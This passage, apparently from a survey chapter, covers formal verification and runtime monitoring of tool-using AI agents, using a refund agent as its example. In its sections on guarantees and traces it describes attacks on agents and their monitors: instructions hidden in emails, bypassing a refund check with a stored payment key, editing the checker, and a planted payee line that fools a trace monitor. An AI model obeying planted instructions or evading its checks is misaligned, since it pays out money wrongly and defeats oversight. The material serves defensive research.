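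VNN-COMP has rules for borderline counterexamples. If a counterexample violates the property only when the organisers allow an error of 0.0001 in the output, the tool that found it gets full points, but another tool that claims a proof is not penalised and can also score.

### Why most systems check the output instead

The amount of computation an output check needs depends on the rule rather than on the network. The car's shield evaluates one inequality, whether the controller has two units or a billion. The check uses the number the deployed network produced, so rounding inside the network can't invalidate it. It doesn't need access to the weights, which the providers of closed models do not release. It also stays valid after retraining, whereas a proof about the network must be redone every time the weights change.

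A proof about the network alone also leaves out the machine it controls, whereas a shield's proof already includes the machine's physics. For example, proving that y never exceeds 2 m/s² does not show that the car will stop in time. Sasaki (2026) describes a separate competition for tools that analyse the network together with the system it controls.

Verifying the network is most useful where no rule about the output could catch the error. If an image classifier labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, a checker that receives only the label will accept it, because the label is permitted. A local robustness check can at least show that a slightly different image would have produced a different label.

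## What does a passed check guarantee?

When the checker allows a refund, it has established a conditional statement. The refund obeys the shop's rule if four things are true:

1. The specification expresses what the shop meant.
2. The facts and assumptions supplied to the checker are true.
3. Every action that could break the rule passes through the check.
4. The checker is sound.

The solver proves only that the written rule follows from the supplied facts. Engineers have to establish the other conditions by means such as testing, access control and code review. If one of those conditions fails, the log still shows an ordinary pass. The refund may still be fine, but the pass is no longer evidence that it is.

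### Breaking each condition once

The refund rule permits payment to a gift card but does not require the card to belong to the customer who paid. Someone who has taken over a customer's account asks for a 90-dollar refund on a new gift card and keeps the code. The formula is true, so the payment goes through. The written policy was already incomplete, and translating a policy into logic can add further errors.

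The refund minus a 25-dollar return fee illustrates the second condition. It passed the check without the order total because the shop accepts no orders above 120 dollars. If an old business order for 300 dollars is still in the database and is refunded, the solver still returns "unsat", and the shop pays out 275 dollars without approval. The solver's reasoning is correct, but the premise that no order exceeds 120 dollars is false.

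The guarantee also depends on assumptions about what happens after the check. *Agentao* (2026), which presents a runtime for tool-using agents, states that the runtime cannot guarantee that an external service will behave correctly after the runtime authorises a request. For example, a payment provider could execute a valid 60-dollar refund three times, giving the customer 180 dollars.

Facts about the current case can also be false. For example, an agent may report an approval that was never given because an instruction hidden in an email told it to. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a gate that takes facts only from real tool results and the user's own messages, never from the agent. Each confirmation covers only one attempt, so retrying a failed call requires a new one. The shop would need a stricter gate, because it can't rely on customers to report what a manager approved.

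The third condition fails if the agent has another way to pay. If it can run scripts and the payment provider's access key is in a file on the same machine, it can send 140 dollars without calling the refund tool. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, treats the language model as an adversary and assumes only that the runtime can intercept its every tool call before it reaches the host's interfaces. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) adds that the monitored program must not be able to alter the monitor. An agent that can edit the checker's files could raise the limit.

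The fourth condition can fail without any bug in the solver. Suppose the program around it blocks a call only when the solver returns "sat". If the solver runs out of time and returns "unknown", the program allows the call and pays the 140 dollars.

Some rules contain a term that no program can evaluate reliably. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theory of guardrails for tool-using agents, cites the example of "contains personal data", which only a fallible judge can assess in a message. The paper therefore uses "certified" only to mean that a guardrail either enforces a rule, taking the judgments of such terms as fixed, or keeps the risk below a bound under stated statistical assumptions.

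### What stopping a program can enforce

Even if all four conditions hold, a monitor cannot enforce every rule. Schneider studied monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it when the next step would break the rule. Their position restricts the rules they can enforce in three ways:

- The monitor sees only one execution, so the rule must judge each execution on its own.
- The program may end at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a breach through in the hope that a later step will repair it.
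- The monitor has to act at some definite step, so every breach must show after finitely many steps.

Rules that meet all three requirements are safety properties. In symbols, with σ for an execution and σ[..i] for its first i steps:

σ breaks the rule ⇔ for some i, every execution that begins with σ[..i] breaks the rule

The refund limit is a safety property because once the trace contains an unapproved payment of 140 dollars, no later step can make it comply. "Every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets it" is a liveness property. However long a customer has waited, the agent could still pay at the next step, so the monitor can never declare a breach. Stopping the agent would only ensure that the customer is never paid.

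Schneider illustrates the difference with a seller who, once a customer has paid, may do nothing except deliver the service. A monitor can enforce this rule, but the seller can still keep the money and do nothing. The monitor cannot enforce a rule that payment guarantees service.

A deadline turns the liveness rule into a safety property, because a refund that has not arrived after three days breaches the rule. A monitor that can only stop the agent still cannot enforce the deadline, since time keeps passing after the agent stops. The monitor could enforce a limit counted in the agent's steps, for example by blocking the eleventh other action when the agent may take at most ten before paying.

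### Holding actions back

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can delay actions and add its own. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) models such monitors as edit automata. Their output must obey the rule, and an execution that already obeys it must come out unchanged.

This helps with the task that was left half finished when the checker blocked a refund after the cancellation. An edit automaton could enforce the rule that every cancellation comes with its refund:

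1. The agent proposes the cancellation. The monitor reports success but holds the action back.
2. The agent proposes the refund. If it is permitted, the monitor carries out both actions in order.
3. If the refund is forbidden or never comes, the monitor drops the cancellation and the order stands.

This rule is not a safety property, because a cancellation breaks it only until the refund is issued. Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce every "infinite renewal property", provided that doing nothing is allowed and a program can decide whether any finite trace complies. Under such a property, an infinite execution is valid exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are valid. A valid execution therefore keeps reaching points where the trace so far complies, and at each one the monitor can release the actions it has held. All safety properties and some liveness properties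 are infinite renewal properties.

Other liveness properties do not. Take the rule that the agent must eventually close every case it opens, and suppose the cases overlap:

open 1, open 2, close 1, open 3, close 2, open 4, close 3, …

The agent eventually closes every case, so the execution is valid. But from the first step onwards at least one case is always open, as might happen in a busy shop, so the monitor never reaches a point where it can release anything.

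Holding back an action also requires that nobody outside needs its real effect yet. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, the monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it. Tether, the monitor for terminal commands described earlier, works because changes in its disposable file layer stay invisible until it releases them. *What Can Be Enforced?* lists four features of agents that strain the older theory: irreversible outside effects, fallible judgments, actions that carry unlimited data, and untrusted content that influences what the agent proposes.

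To guarantee that a refund eventually arrives, a monitor could insert the missing payment itself, but it would need the payment credentials, and the provider's system would have to be working. A liveness guarantee therefore depends on assumptions about the outside world that a rule against overpayment doesn't need.

### Rules that compare several traces

Suppose the shop gives the agent a secret fraud score, and the agent must not reveal it. The agent tells each customer that the refund will take either two days or five. Four kinds of run are possible:

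| Fraud score | Reply |
|---|---|
| low | two days |
| low | five days |
| high | two days |
| high | five days |

If all four runs are equally common, the reply reveals nothing about the score. Without the second and third rows, the reply reveals the score exactly, even though both remaining runs were harmless before.

Removing some runs cannot make the others break a rule that judges each run on its own, but it can make them break an information-flow rule. Schneider uses this argument to show that information-flow rules are not properties of single executions. For example, monitoring one customer's reply of "five days" cannot show whether the reply leaks anything, because that depends on what reply other customers would have received. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term "hyperproperties" for rules about whole sets of traces.

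*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) points out that robustness is also a rule of this kind, because it compares runs on neighbouring inputs. Network verifiers can prove it only because they analyse a range of inputs at once.

A monitor can enforce a stricter rule that implies the one the designer wants. For example, the shop could keep the fraud score away from the agent that writes to customers. Tether's ban on secret data in the agent's working memory is another such rule. Stricter rules can also block harmless actions, as Tether's did with file searches.

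### When the agent submits a program

An agent may also write a program and ask to run it, and a gatekeeper may have to decide from the code alone. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, asks which verdicts the gatekeeper can support with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For the rule "never perform the forbidden action", the gatekeeper can confirm every violation by running the program until the action occurs, but no method can confirm every case of compliance. For secrecy and for "every request eventually gets an answer", no method can confirm every violation, and none can confirm every case of compliance.

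The proof uses programs whose safety depends on an unrelated mathematical question. One of them checks each even number above 2 and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or refuted. A gatekeeper that could certify all safe programs could settle every question of this form, including whether an arbitrary computation ever halts. Turing showed that no procedure can decide this for every computation.

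A time limit makes the rule decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in a sandbox for the permitted time. A gatekeeper that reads the code instead must still spend roughly the whole time limit on some programs if it is to be right about all of them. This is because a program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of what the verdict predicts, which makes any verdict that arrives within the limit wrong. Such programs were rare in Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs, so the difficulty comes mainly from programs built to defeat the gatekeeper.

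None of this affects the refund check, which evaluates a fixed rule on a few values. The gatekeeper can screen submitted programs without classifying all of them. Pérez-Acle shows that it needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and excludes every forbidden one. For example, a shop could admit only loop-free scripts made from ten approved operations, and refuse or sandbox the rest.

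In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) proves that every checker of prompts leaves some true statement about a forbidden prompt unverified, and concludes that every finite set of guardrails has some prompt that evades it. The unverified statement is about the length of programs that output the prompt, though, not whether the prompt is harmful. The paper counts approval workflows and policy engines as guardrails, but its proof does not cover a check on structured actions such as the refund rule, because that check uses an amount, an approval and a payment method to reach a verdict and does not interpret a prompt.

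### What the trace has to record

A monitor can enforce a rule about the past only if the trace contains the relevant events. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested how often traces contain them. They replayed recorded agent runs through MonPoly, an existing monitor for rules about time and data, without running any agent. The two main collections of runs were AgentDojo, in which attackers plant instructions in emails and other content to hijack an agent, and STAC, which has 483 chains of harmless-looking tool calls that end in a harmful one.

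Five general rules required prior approval for risky actions: deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or devices. The monitor flagged 71.8% of the STAC chains and 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo. It also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%).

Temporal logic contributed almost nothing to these results. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an approval, so the approval condition was never met and the monitor flagged every action of a risky type. A keyword list would have given the same verdicts. In the banking tasks, where both attackers and customers move money, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

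A better rule uses information that the traces do contain. It permits a transfer only to a payee who appeared earlier in the account data:

∀p: transfer(p) → ◆ known_payee(p)

The symbol ◆ means "at some earlier point". The new rule raised false alarms on 24% of harmless banking runs, compared with 44% for the general rule about moving money, but detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs. When Kekatos and colleagues pooled 700 harmless runs from many models, the new rule again reduced false alarms, removing 75 and adding none.

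However, the attacker can write into the trace. The researchers added one line, formatted like account data, that named the attacker as a payee. The monitor then accepted 94% of the banking transfers it had flagged. A similar line in the office tasks made it accept 99% of the flagged emails. The attack did not depend on misleading a language model, because the monitor itself treated the line as a genuine record.

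The repaired rule accepts a payee only if the name came back from a lookup that the agent had made. The planted line then never worked, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. The weak and repaired rules give identical results on traces without an attack, so a test without an attacker would not have shown the difference. The repair would not help if the attacker controlled the tool that answers the lookup.

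Better logging alone would not supply the missing approvals. An AgentDojo run has a single user message, at the start, so the user can't approve anything the agent proposes. In τ-bench, where the agent has to ask before it changes a record, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contained explicit permission before the change. Both attack collections lacked timestamps, so the researchers had to write their own logs to test a rule that consent expires after 24 hours. On those logs, MonPoly passed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export 48 hours after consent.

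Kekatos and colleagues propose that each event should record twelve fields, including the time, the source of the data, an approval identifier, and the state before and after the action. Even a complete trace would leave some harm undetected, because in about 29% of the STAC cases the harm lies in the meaning of a text, which rules about the structure of calls cannot judge. The study also measured only what the monitor would have flagged, and a blocked agent may try something else.

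### Guarantees for general-purpose AI

The refund rule depends on a few values that the shop can look up. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar structure for AI systems with far wider abilities. In this structure, a world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

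In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argue for proof on the grounds that even a system far more intelligent than people cannot do what is mathematically impossible. They expect AI systems to help find the proofs, which a much simpler program can then check. This already happened on a small scale with Tether's policy.

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof applies only to a model of the world, and that nobody can model physical and social harm accurately enough for the proof to hold in the world itself. To check the refund agent against "Never refund more than 100 dollars without approval", a solver needs only the refund amount and the approval record. Even a perfect solver could not check "Never cause a customer serious hardship", because that would take an accurate model of the customer's finances, health and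 state of mind, and of how each possible reply might affect them.

One reply is that the world model can include uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues aim for quantitative guarantees that do not require exact prediction, such as a bound on the probability of harm. The shields described earlier do this for driving, but they depend on a few quantities, such as the braking rate, that engineers can measure repeatedly under known conditions. Nobody has comparable measurements of how a society would respond to a new kind of AI system, and a bound wide enough to cover every possible response would forbid almost everything.

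Another reply is to claim less. Metere proves only that an agent's packaged skills stay within the capabilities they declare, and does not try to verify the language model. The proof does not cover harm the agent could do with permitted capabilities, such as giving bad advice in a message it is allowed to send. This claim is much weaker than general safety, but engineers can check its assumptions.

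A different objection comes from logic. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary general-purpose system is aligned, and that some safe systems cannot be proved safe within a given formal framework. This rules out a verifier that gives the right answer for every system, but not proofs about particular systems designed to be provable. A regulator or company could refuse to run any system that lacks such a proof. That policy would be incomplete, because it would reject some safe systems, but it could still be sound. Dickson's objection is harder to answer, because a proof gives no protection if the world model behind it is wrong.

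## How reliably can rules and answers be translated into logic?

A solver can test the refund rule only after someone has translated it from the shop's handbook into logic. If the agent also answers customers' questions in ordinary language, each answer needs translating too. A team translates the handbook once, before deployment, and has time to review and correct the result, but a language model translates each answer while the customer waits, and nobody reviews its work.

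Structured tool calls mostly avoid the second translation, because a call with `"amount": 140` already contains the value the rule needs. A prose answer such as "I can pay your 140 dollars today" still has to be translated. AWS sells a tool for such answers, Automated Reasoning checks, as part of Bedrock, its service for running language models. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani et al., 2025) describes how the tool makes both translations.

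### From a handbook to rules

The tool splits the policy document into passages. For each passage, a language model declares variables and writes rules in SMT-LIB. The tool then merges variables that appear to mean the same thing and combines the rules. A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. Leaving out the payment method, the refund limit might become:

```
(=> (<= amount 100) payable)
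(=> (and (> amount 100) approved) payable)
(=> (and (> amount 100) (not approved)) (not payable))
(>= amount 0)
```

The symbol `=>` means "if … then". Each variable also has an English description, which later helps translate answers into logic. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls these descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy. For example, the description of a variable for months of service should state that "2 years" means 24.

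Experts can review the rules in SMT-LIB, and other staff can read them as English sentences that the tool builds from templates. A solver looks for contradictory rules and generates test cases. Since June 2026 the tool can also find changes that would make a policy pass its tests, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). A policy that passes its tests can still be wrong in cases they don't cover, as with Google's access policies.

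*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) reports five extractions from the same loan policy, with 33 of 37 distinct rules found every time. This shows that the extraction is stable but does not establish that the rules are correct, because a model can misread the same sentence in the same way five times.

### From an answer to a result code

When the agent answers a customer, several language models translate the question and answer into premises P, the facts of the case, and a claim C, the conclusion drawn from them. In "Your refund is 80 dollars, so I can pay it now", P is `amount = 80` and C is `payable`. With M for the rules, the result follows from up to three satisfiability tests:

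1. If M ∧ P is unsatisfiable, the result is IMPOSSIBLE.
2. If M ∧ P ∧ C is unsatisfiable, the claim must be false, and the result is INVALID.
3. If M ∧ P ∧ ¬C is unsatisfiable, the claim must be true, and the result is VALID.
4. If all three are satisfiable, the rules and premises do not settle the claim, and the result is SATISFIABLE.

The tool must test for IMPOSSIBLE first, because contradictory premises make every claim provable. Three more codes cover text that the tool cannot translate reliably or cannot process at all.

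| Code | Meaning | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | The claim follows from the rules and premises | "Your refund is 80 dollars, so I can pay it now." |
| INVALID | The claim contradicts them | "Nobody has approved your 140-dollar refund, but I can pay it now." |
| SATISFIABLE | The claim could be true or false | "Your refund is 140 dollars, so I can pay it now." |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises conflict with each other or with the rules, or the rules conflict | "Your refund is minus 20 dollars, so I can pay it now." |
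| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | Too few of the translations agree | "They said that one was fine." |
| TOO_COMPLEX | The text or the logic exceeds the tool's limits | A long answer with hundreds of connected claims |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | Some or all of the text matches no variable | "We are open on Sundays." |

SATISFIABLE means that the claim is true in some scenarios and false in others, but it is easy to mistake for a pass. In the example, the tool would return one scenario with a manager's approval, in which the claim is true, and one without, in which it is false. Comparing the two shows that the agent has to look up the approval.

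An IMPOSSIBLE result can reveal a fault in the translated rules. Bayless and colleagues tested an airline policy that refuses refunds to passengers who did not travel although their flight operated, but later makes an exception for passengers who were denied boarding. The language model had translated these passages into two unconditional rules, so for a passenger who was denied boarding, one rule required a refund and the other forbade it.

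A VALID result covers only the parts of an answer that the variables capture. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which may pass if no variable records whether a note is fake. The tool can list untranslated parts, but it only reports its findings, so the application has to read the list and do any blocking.

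### Confidence as agreement

The tool gives each translated claim a confidence score, which is the share of translations that support it. Translations can support the same claim without using the same formula, because a solver tests whether each one implies "if P, then C". For example, `amount > 100` and `not (amount <= 100)` count as the same condition.

Suppose the agent writes "I can't see why we wouldn't pay this." Two models translate the claim as `payable`, and a third misreads the double negative and translates it as `not payable`. The first reading scores 2/3 and the second 1/3. The default threshold requires all three to agree, so the result is TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS. With a threshold of 2/3, the majority reading would go on to the solver.

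A higher threshold stops more mistranslations but also leaves more correct answers unconfirmed. A score of 1.0 means only that the models agreed, not that they were certain to be right.

### What "99%" measures

Bayless and colleagues tested the tool on 522 cases and reported 99.2% soundness, but the tool confirmed only 15.6% of the correct answers. A later version of *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, used 563 cases based on questions about 59 documents. Of these, 377 have correct answers and 14 have no answer in the document. The team made the other 172 by altering correct answers, for instance by removing a necessary condition or reversing the conclusion. The team ran each case three times, which gave 1,131 decisions on correct answers and 558 on the rest. Nobody corrected the extracted rules beforehand.

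| Method | Correct answers confirmed (of 1,131) | Other answers wrongly confirmed (of 558) | Share of confirmed answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Two of three translations agree | 191 | 14 | 6.8% |
| All three agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 7.3% |

With all three translations in agreement, soundness was 99.4% and the tool confirmed 14.9% of the correct answers. "Soundness" here is a statistic, not the logical property defined earlier. It is the share of all decisions that were not wrongful confirmations:

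1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%

A tool that never confirmed anything would score 100% on this measure. An and colleagues acknowledge that it rewards abstention, but they chose it because companies that run chatbots want to know how likely a request is to end in a wrongly confirmed answer. A customer who has just received a confirmed answer needs to know how often confirmed answers are wrong, which was 5.6% of the time in this test.

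Claude, a single language model that read the document and judged the answer directly, confirmed almost four times as many correct answers as the formal tool, and the share of its confirmations that were wrong was only slightly higher. The formal tool has the advantage of naming the rules behind each verdict, so a person can audit them. The errors in the altered answers may also differ from the mistakes that language models make in practice.

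AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". Accuracy usually means the share of all verdicts that are right. In An and colleagues' test, that share was 42.4%, and the tool's only result near 99% was soundness. The announcement predates their paper and may rest on other tests. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* later limited the figure to "unambiguous translations", which excludes cases where the models disagree about what the answer means.

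The agent can use the tool's feedback to revise an unconfirmed answer. On policies from six companies, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers the tool judged VALID from 9% to 46%. Within five rounds, revision succeeded for 83% of INVALID answers and 69% of SATISFIABLE ones, but for only 25% of ambiguous ones. It succeeded for none of the IMPOSSIBLE ones, because rewriting an answer can't fix a fault in the rules.

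*PolicyLLM* presents a similar system, which turns policies into decision graphs and validates them with Z3. It had the best results of ten methods on a compliance benchmark, but it missed 28% of what it should have found (recall of 0.72), and 23% of what it reported was wrong (precision of 0.77).

### When "unless" becomes "if"

Bayless and colleagues list negations and nested clauses among the causes of wrong translations. Suppose the shop's handbook contains this sentence:

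"The agent may not refund more than 100 dollars unless a manager has approved it."

The correct formula is ¬(amount > 100 ∧ ¬approved). A model that reads "unless" as "if" writes ¬(amount > 100 ∧ approved) instead. The agent now proposes a refund of 140 dollars that nobody has approved. The checker gives the solver the facts and the negation of the misread rule:

amount = 140 ∧ ¬approved ∧ (amount > 100 ∧ approved)

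No values satisfy this, because `approved` would have to be both true and false. The solver correctly returns "unsat". This proves that the refund obeys the misread rule, so the checker pays out the 140 dollars.

| Refund | Manager approved | Handbook | Misread rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 dollars | no | pay | pay |
| 60 dollars | yes | pay | pay |
| 140 dollars | no | refuse | pay |
| 140 dollars | yes | pay | refuse |

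The misread rule creates no contradiction, so a search for contradictions will not find it. It also gives the right result for every refund up to 100 dollars. If large refunds are rare, the shop may not notice the error until the checker blocks one that a manager did approve. The confidence score will not reveal the error either, because the solver tests an answer against the wrong rule even when all three models translate that answer perfectly.

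*Executable Governance for AI* (2025) describes a test for this kind of mistake. The test rewords the source sentence slightly and checks whether the extracted rule changes when it should not. For example, "Refunds above 100 dollars require a manager's approval" should give the same formula as the handbook's sentence.

### Static tests on extracted rules

Some faulty rules are easier to find because they cannot work at all. In *NOMOS*, which turns written policies into gates for tool calls, a language model translated "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two lookups that perform the login, until the user had logged in. No conversation could have got past the login. Other rules depended on arguments that their tools do not accept.

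NOMOS finds such faults by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments, without a solver or a language model. It repaired or rejected 36.7% of the 79 candidate rules for an airline and 13.2% of the 53 for a retailer. Ten airline rules and five retail rules passed all its filters. With these rules in place, the share of record-changing calls that broke a reference version of the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. A stronger language model made some of the same mistakes, and 6 of its 91 candidate rules used an argument that did not exist.

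NOMOS also replays the rules on recordings of an unguarded agent. If a rule would have refused at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful runs, it is probably wrong. One rule in development would have refused 95.9%.

The misread refund rule would probably pass both tests. It uses real arguments and can be satisfied. In a replay it would block only the approved refunds above 100 dollars, which may be far fewer than 90% of the total. A replay that checks for excessive refusals also cannot detect a rule that permits too much. In one test, an attacker's calendar entry got through because the extracted rule was weaker than the sentence it came from.

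### Comparing two formalisations

If two people separately translate the handbook into logic and one of them misreads "unless", a solver can find a case that one formula permits and the other forbids, such as a 140-dollar refund with approval. A shop manager who can't read logic can still decide whether the agent should give the refund in that case.

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, automate this comparison to create tests for agents from procedure manuals. For each task, a language model writes a list of checks on the agent's tool calls. In a separate step, it writes a model of the procedure, which states when each tool may run and what it changes. Z3 then searches in both directions for sequences of up to 16 calls:

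- A sequence that passes the checks but breaks the procedure suggests that a check is missing or the procedure is too strict.
- A sequence that follows the procedure but fails exactly one check suggests that this check is too strict or the procedure too loose.

For each conflict, a language model decides which side to correct, and the search starts again. Of 703 generated test cases, 297 passed. The team read all of these and removed 12, leaving 285, or about 41% of the original number. Many of the others might have passed after more rounds or a human review.

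The team found no case in which GPT-5.4 had made the same mistake on both sides, which is encouraging because it wrote both from the same text. But even if the reviewers missed nothing, zero in 297 is compatible with a true rate of about 1%. The cases that failed to converge may also have come from the passages easiest to misread.

A different comparison needs only one initial formula. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett have a model translate the formula into English and then back into logic, and test whether the two formulas are equivalent. A mistake in the first translation can pass this test. For example, the misread rule becomes "The agent may not refund more than 100 dollars if a manager has approved it", which translates back into the same formula. A person comparing that sentence with the original rule would see the error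 at once.

### Verifiers that reject everything

An agent can also write the checking program directly from a task description. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 language models on 222 such tasks, with 4,993 hidden test cases. The cases include several valid ways to complete a task, ordinary errors, and deliberate attempts to fool the checking program.

Depending on the model, the verifiers rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the bad solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of the good ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best balance, rejecting 94.6% of the bad solutions and accepting 67.4% of the good ones. On average across models, verifiers that examined tool calls accepted 79.2% of good solutions, while those that examined the resulting system state accepted 27.7%.

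Much of the apparent strictness came from broken verifiers. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed in detail, verifiers that rejected every solution to their task caused 87.9% to 96.0% of the false rejections. Testing each verifier on one solution known to be correct would have exposed the fault.

The agents tested their verifiers, but often with solutions that shared the verifiers' mistaken assumptions. In a banking task, a verifier accepted only tools on a list that omitted a harmless lookup of the customer's past disputes. The agent's test solution omitted the lookup too. All nine valid solutions in the hidden tests included it, so the verifier rejected them.

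People also make such mistakes. Yin and colleagues dropped 45 of their 267 initial tasks because the benchmarks' existing verifiers or answer keys were faulty. In 35 of these tasks, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed.

### Errors that every translation shares

Repeated translation works best when the errors are independent. In An and colleagues' test, a single translation led to wrongful confirmations in 27 of 558 decisions, or 4.8%. If three translations erred independently at that rate, all three would err together about once in 9,000 decisions. Requiring all three to agree still left 10 wrongful confirmations in 558 decisions, or one in 56, so most of these errors must have come from something the translations had in common.

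The translations share the extracted rules, so a misread "unless" affects all of them. They also share the variable descriptions. If the description of `approved` reads "true when the conversation mentions an approval", three models will set it to true when a customer falsely claims approval, with a confidence of 1.0. No translation can represent a fact that has no variable in the policy, such as whether a gift card belongs to the customer who paid.

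Models can agree on a translation and still be wrong when the source text is ambiguous, because they may all pick the same unintended reading. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) examined the data used to test translation into temporal logic and removed 48.43% of the examples as ambiguous or inconsistent.

The airline policy that Bayless and colleagues examined offers a refund for departure delays of at least five hours, but does not make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight still qualify, which only the airline can settle. After several hours of manual corrections to the rules, the tool confirmed 20 of 44 correct answers about the policy, up from 11, and wrongly confirmed none of the 18 others, down from two. The test was small, and the people correcting the rules had already seen about two-thirds of the questions.

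## Can the solver's own verdict be trusted?

Even if the shop's rule is translated correctly and its facts are true, the payment still depends on the solver's answer, and solvers have bugs. A soundness bug makes a solver return a wrong "sat" or a wrong "unsat". Which error is dangerous depends on how the checker uses the answer. The refund check asserts the facts and the negated rule and pays on "unsat", while Winston and colleagues' checker asserts the rule and allows the call on "sat".

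| Fault | Checker that allows on "unsat" | Checker that allows on "sat" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong "unsat" | Lets a breach through | False block |
| Wrong "sat" | False block | Lets a breach through |
| Correct "sat" with a wrong model | Correct block, misleading counterexample | Correct pass, misleading example |
| Crash, endless loop or "unknown" | Block, if the program refuses by default | Block, if the program refuses by default |

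Many solver bugs don't produce wrong verdicts. *ELFuzz* (2025) reports five bugs in cvc5, none of them a wrong verdict. Two cause crashes and two cause endless loops. The fifth is in an error message and might let an attacker run commands on the machine, who could then bypass the solver's check.

### Searching for wrong answers

Researchers look for solver bugs by fuzzing, which means running the solver on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs. Crashes are easy to notice, but detecting a wrong verdict requires some way to determine the right one.

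Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, build formulas whose answer they know in advance. They take two formulas with the same known answer and tie them together with a new variable. For example, "x > 100" and "y < 25" are both satisfiable. If z stands for x + y, then x can be rewritten as z − y, which gives:

z = x + y ∧ z − y > 100 ∧ y < 25

This formula must also be satisfiable, for instance with x = 101, y = 24 and z = 125, so a solver that returns "unsat" has a soundness bug. Real starting formulas are much longer, and mixing them makes the solver combine steps in unusual ways. In four months the method found 45 confirmed bugs in Z3 and CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, including 29 soundness bugs. The developers had fixed 41 of the 45 by publication.

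The same group's next method was even simpler. It replaces one operator in a formula with another that accepts the same types, such as ≤ with >. The change may alter the correct answer, so the fuzzer runs two solvers on the new formula and compares their answers. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) reports 819 confirmed bugs from a tool of little more than 200 lines. So far, testsmt, the project behind both methods, lists 463 soundness bugs in Z3, CVC4 and cvc5, of which the developers have fixed 324.

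Solvers keep gaining features, and older fuzzers don't test the new ones. *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) has a language model read the documentation of each theory and write small programs that generate valid statements in it. The fuzzer then cuts pieces out of old formulas and fills the gaps with these statements. About ten million test formulas led to 45 bug reports for Z3 and cvc5, of which the developers confirmed 43 and fixed 40. Thirty-five reports described crashes, six described wrong models and four described wrong verdicts. Most of the bugs affected only development versions, but three in Z3 had gone unnoticed for over six years.

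In a six-month campaign on 27 programs, Maltsis and Winterer (2026), in *Typed Template Fuzzing*, reported another 40 bugs in the two solvers. The developers confirmed 37 and fixed 26. One of them made Z3 return "sat" for a formula that amounts to this, with a and b whole numbers:

12 = b × (a / 0.57936)

The equation requires a × b to equal 6.95232, which no two whole numbers can do.

None of these counts is an error rate for the refund check, because fuzzers are built to produce strange formulas and the refund query is a few lines of comparisons. The formulas of Sun and colleagues averaged 4,828 bytes. New and specialised theories seem riskier, and 11 of the bugs that Sun and colleagues found involved theories that were new or specific to one solver. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check in another specialised part of cvc5, which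 could have invalidated proofs about cryptographic programs.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) gives a very small example from Z3's theory of finite sets. The formula requires a set B to contain only numbers from 0 to 3, to include 0, and to have four elements when joined with itself. B = {0, 1, 2, 3} meets all three conditions, but every version of Z3 tested, including one with recent repairs to that theory, returned "unsat" in its default settings. A shop whose rules mention sets of items could avoid this theory by giving each item its own true/false variable. But using only old, heavily used theories doesn't remove the risk, because the 2020 fusion bugs were in the default solvers for arithmetic and strings.

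### Why "unsat" is harder to check

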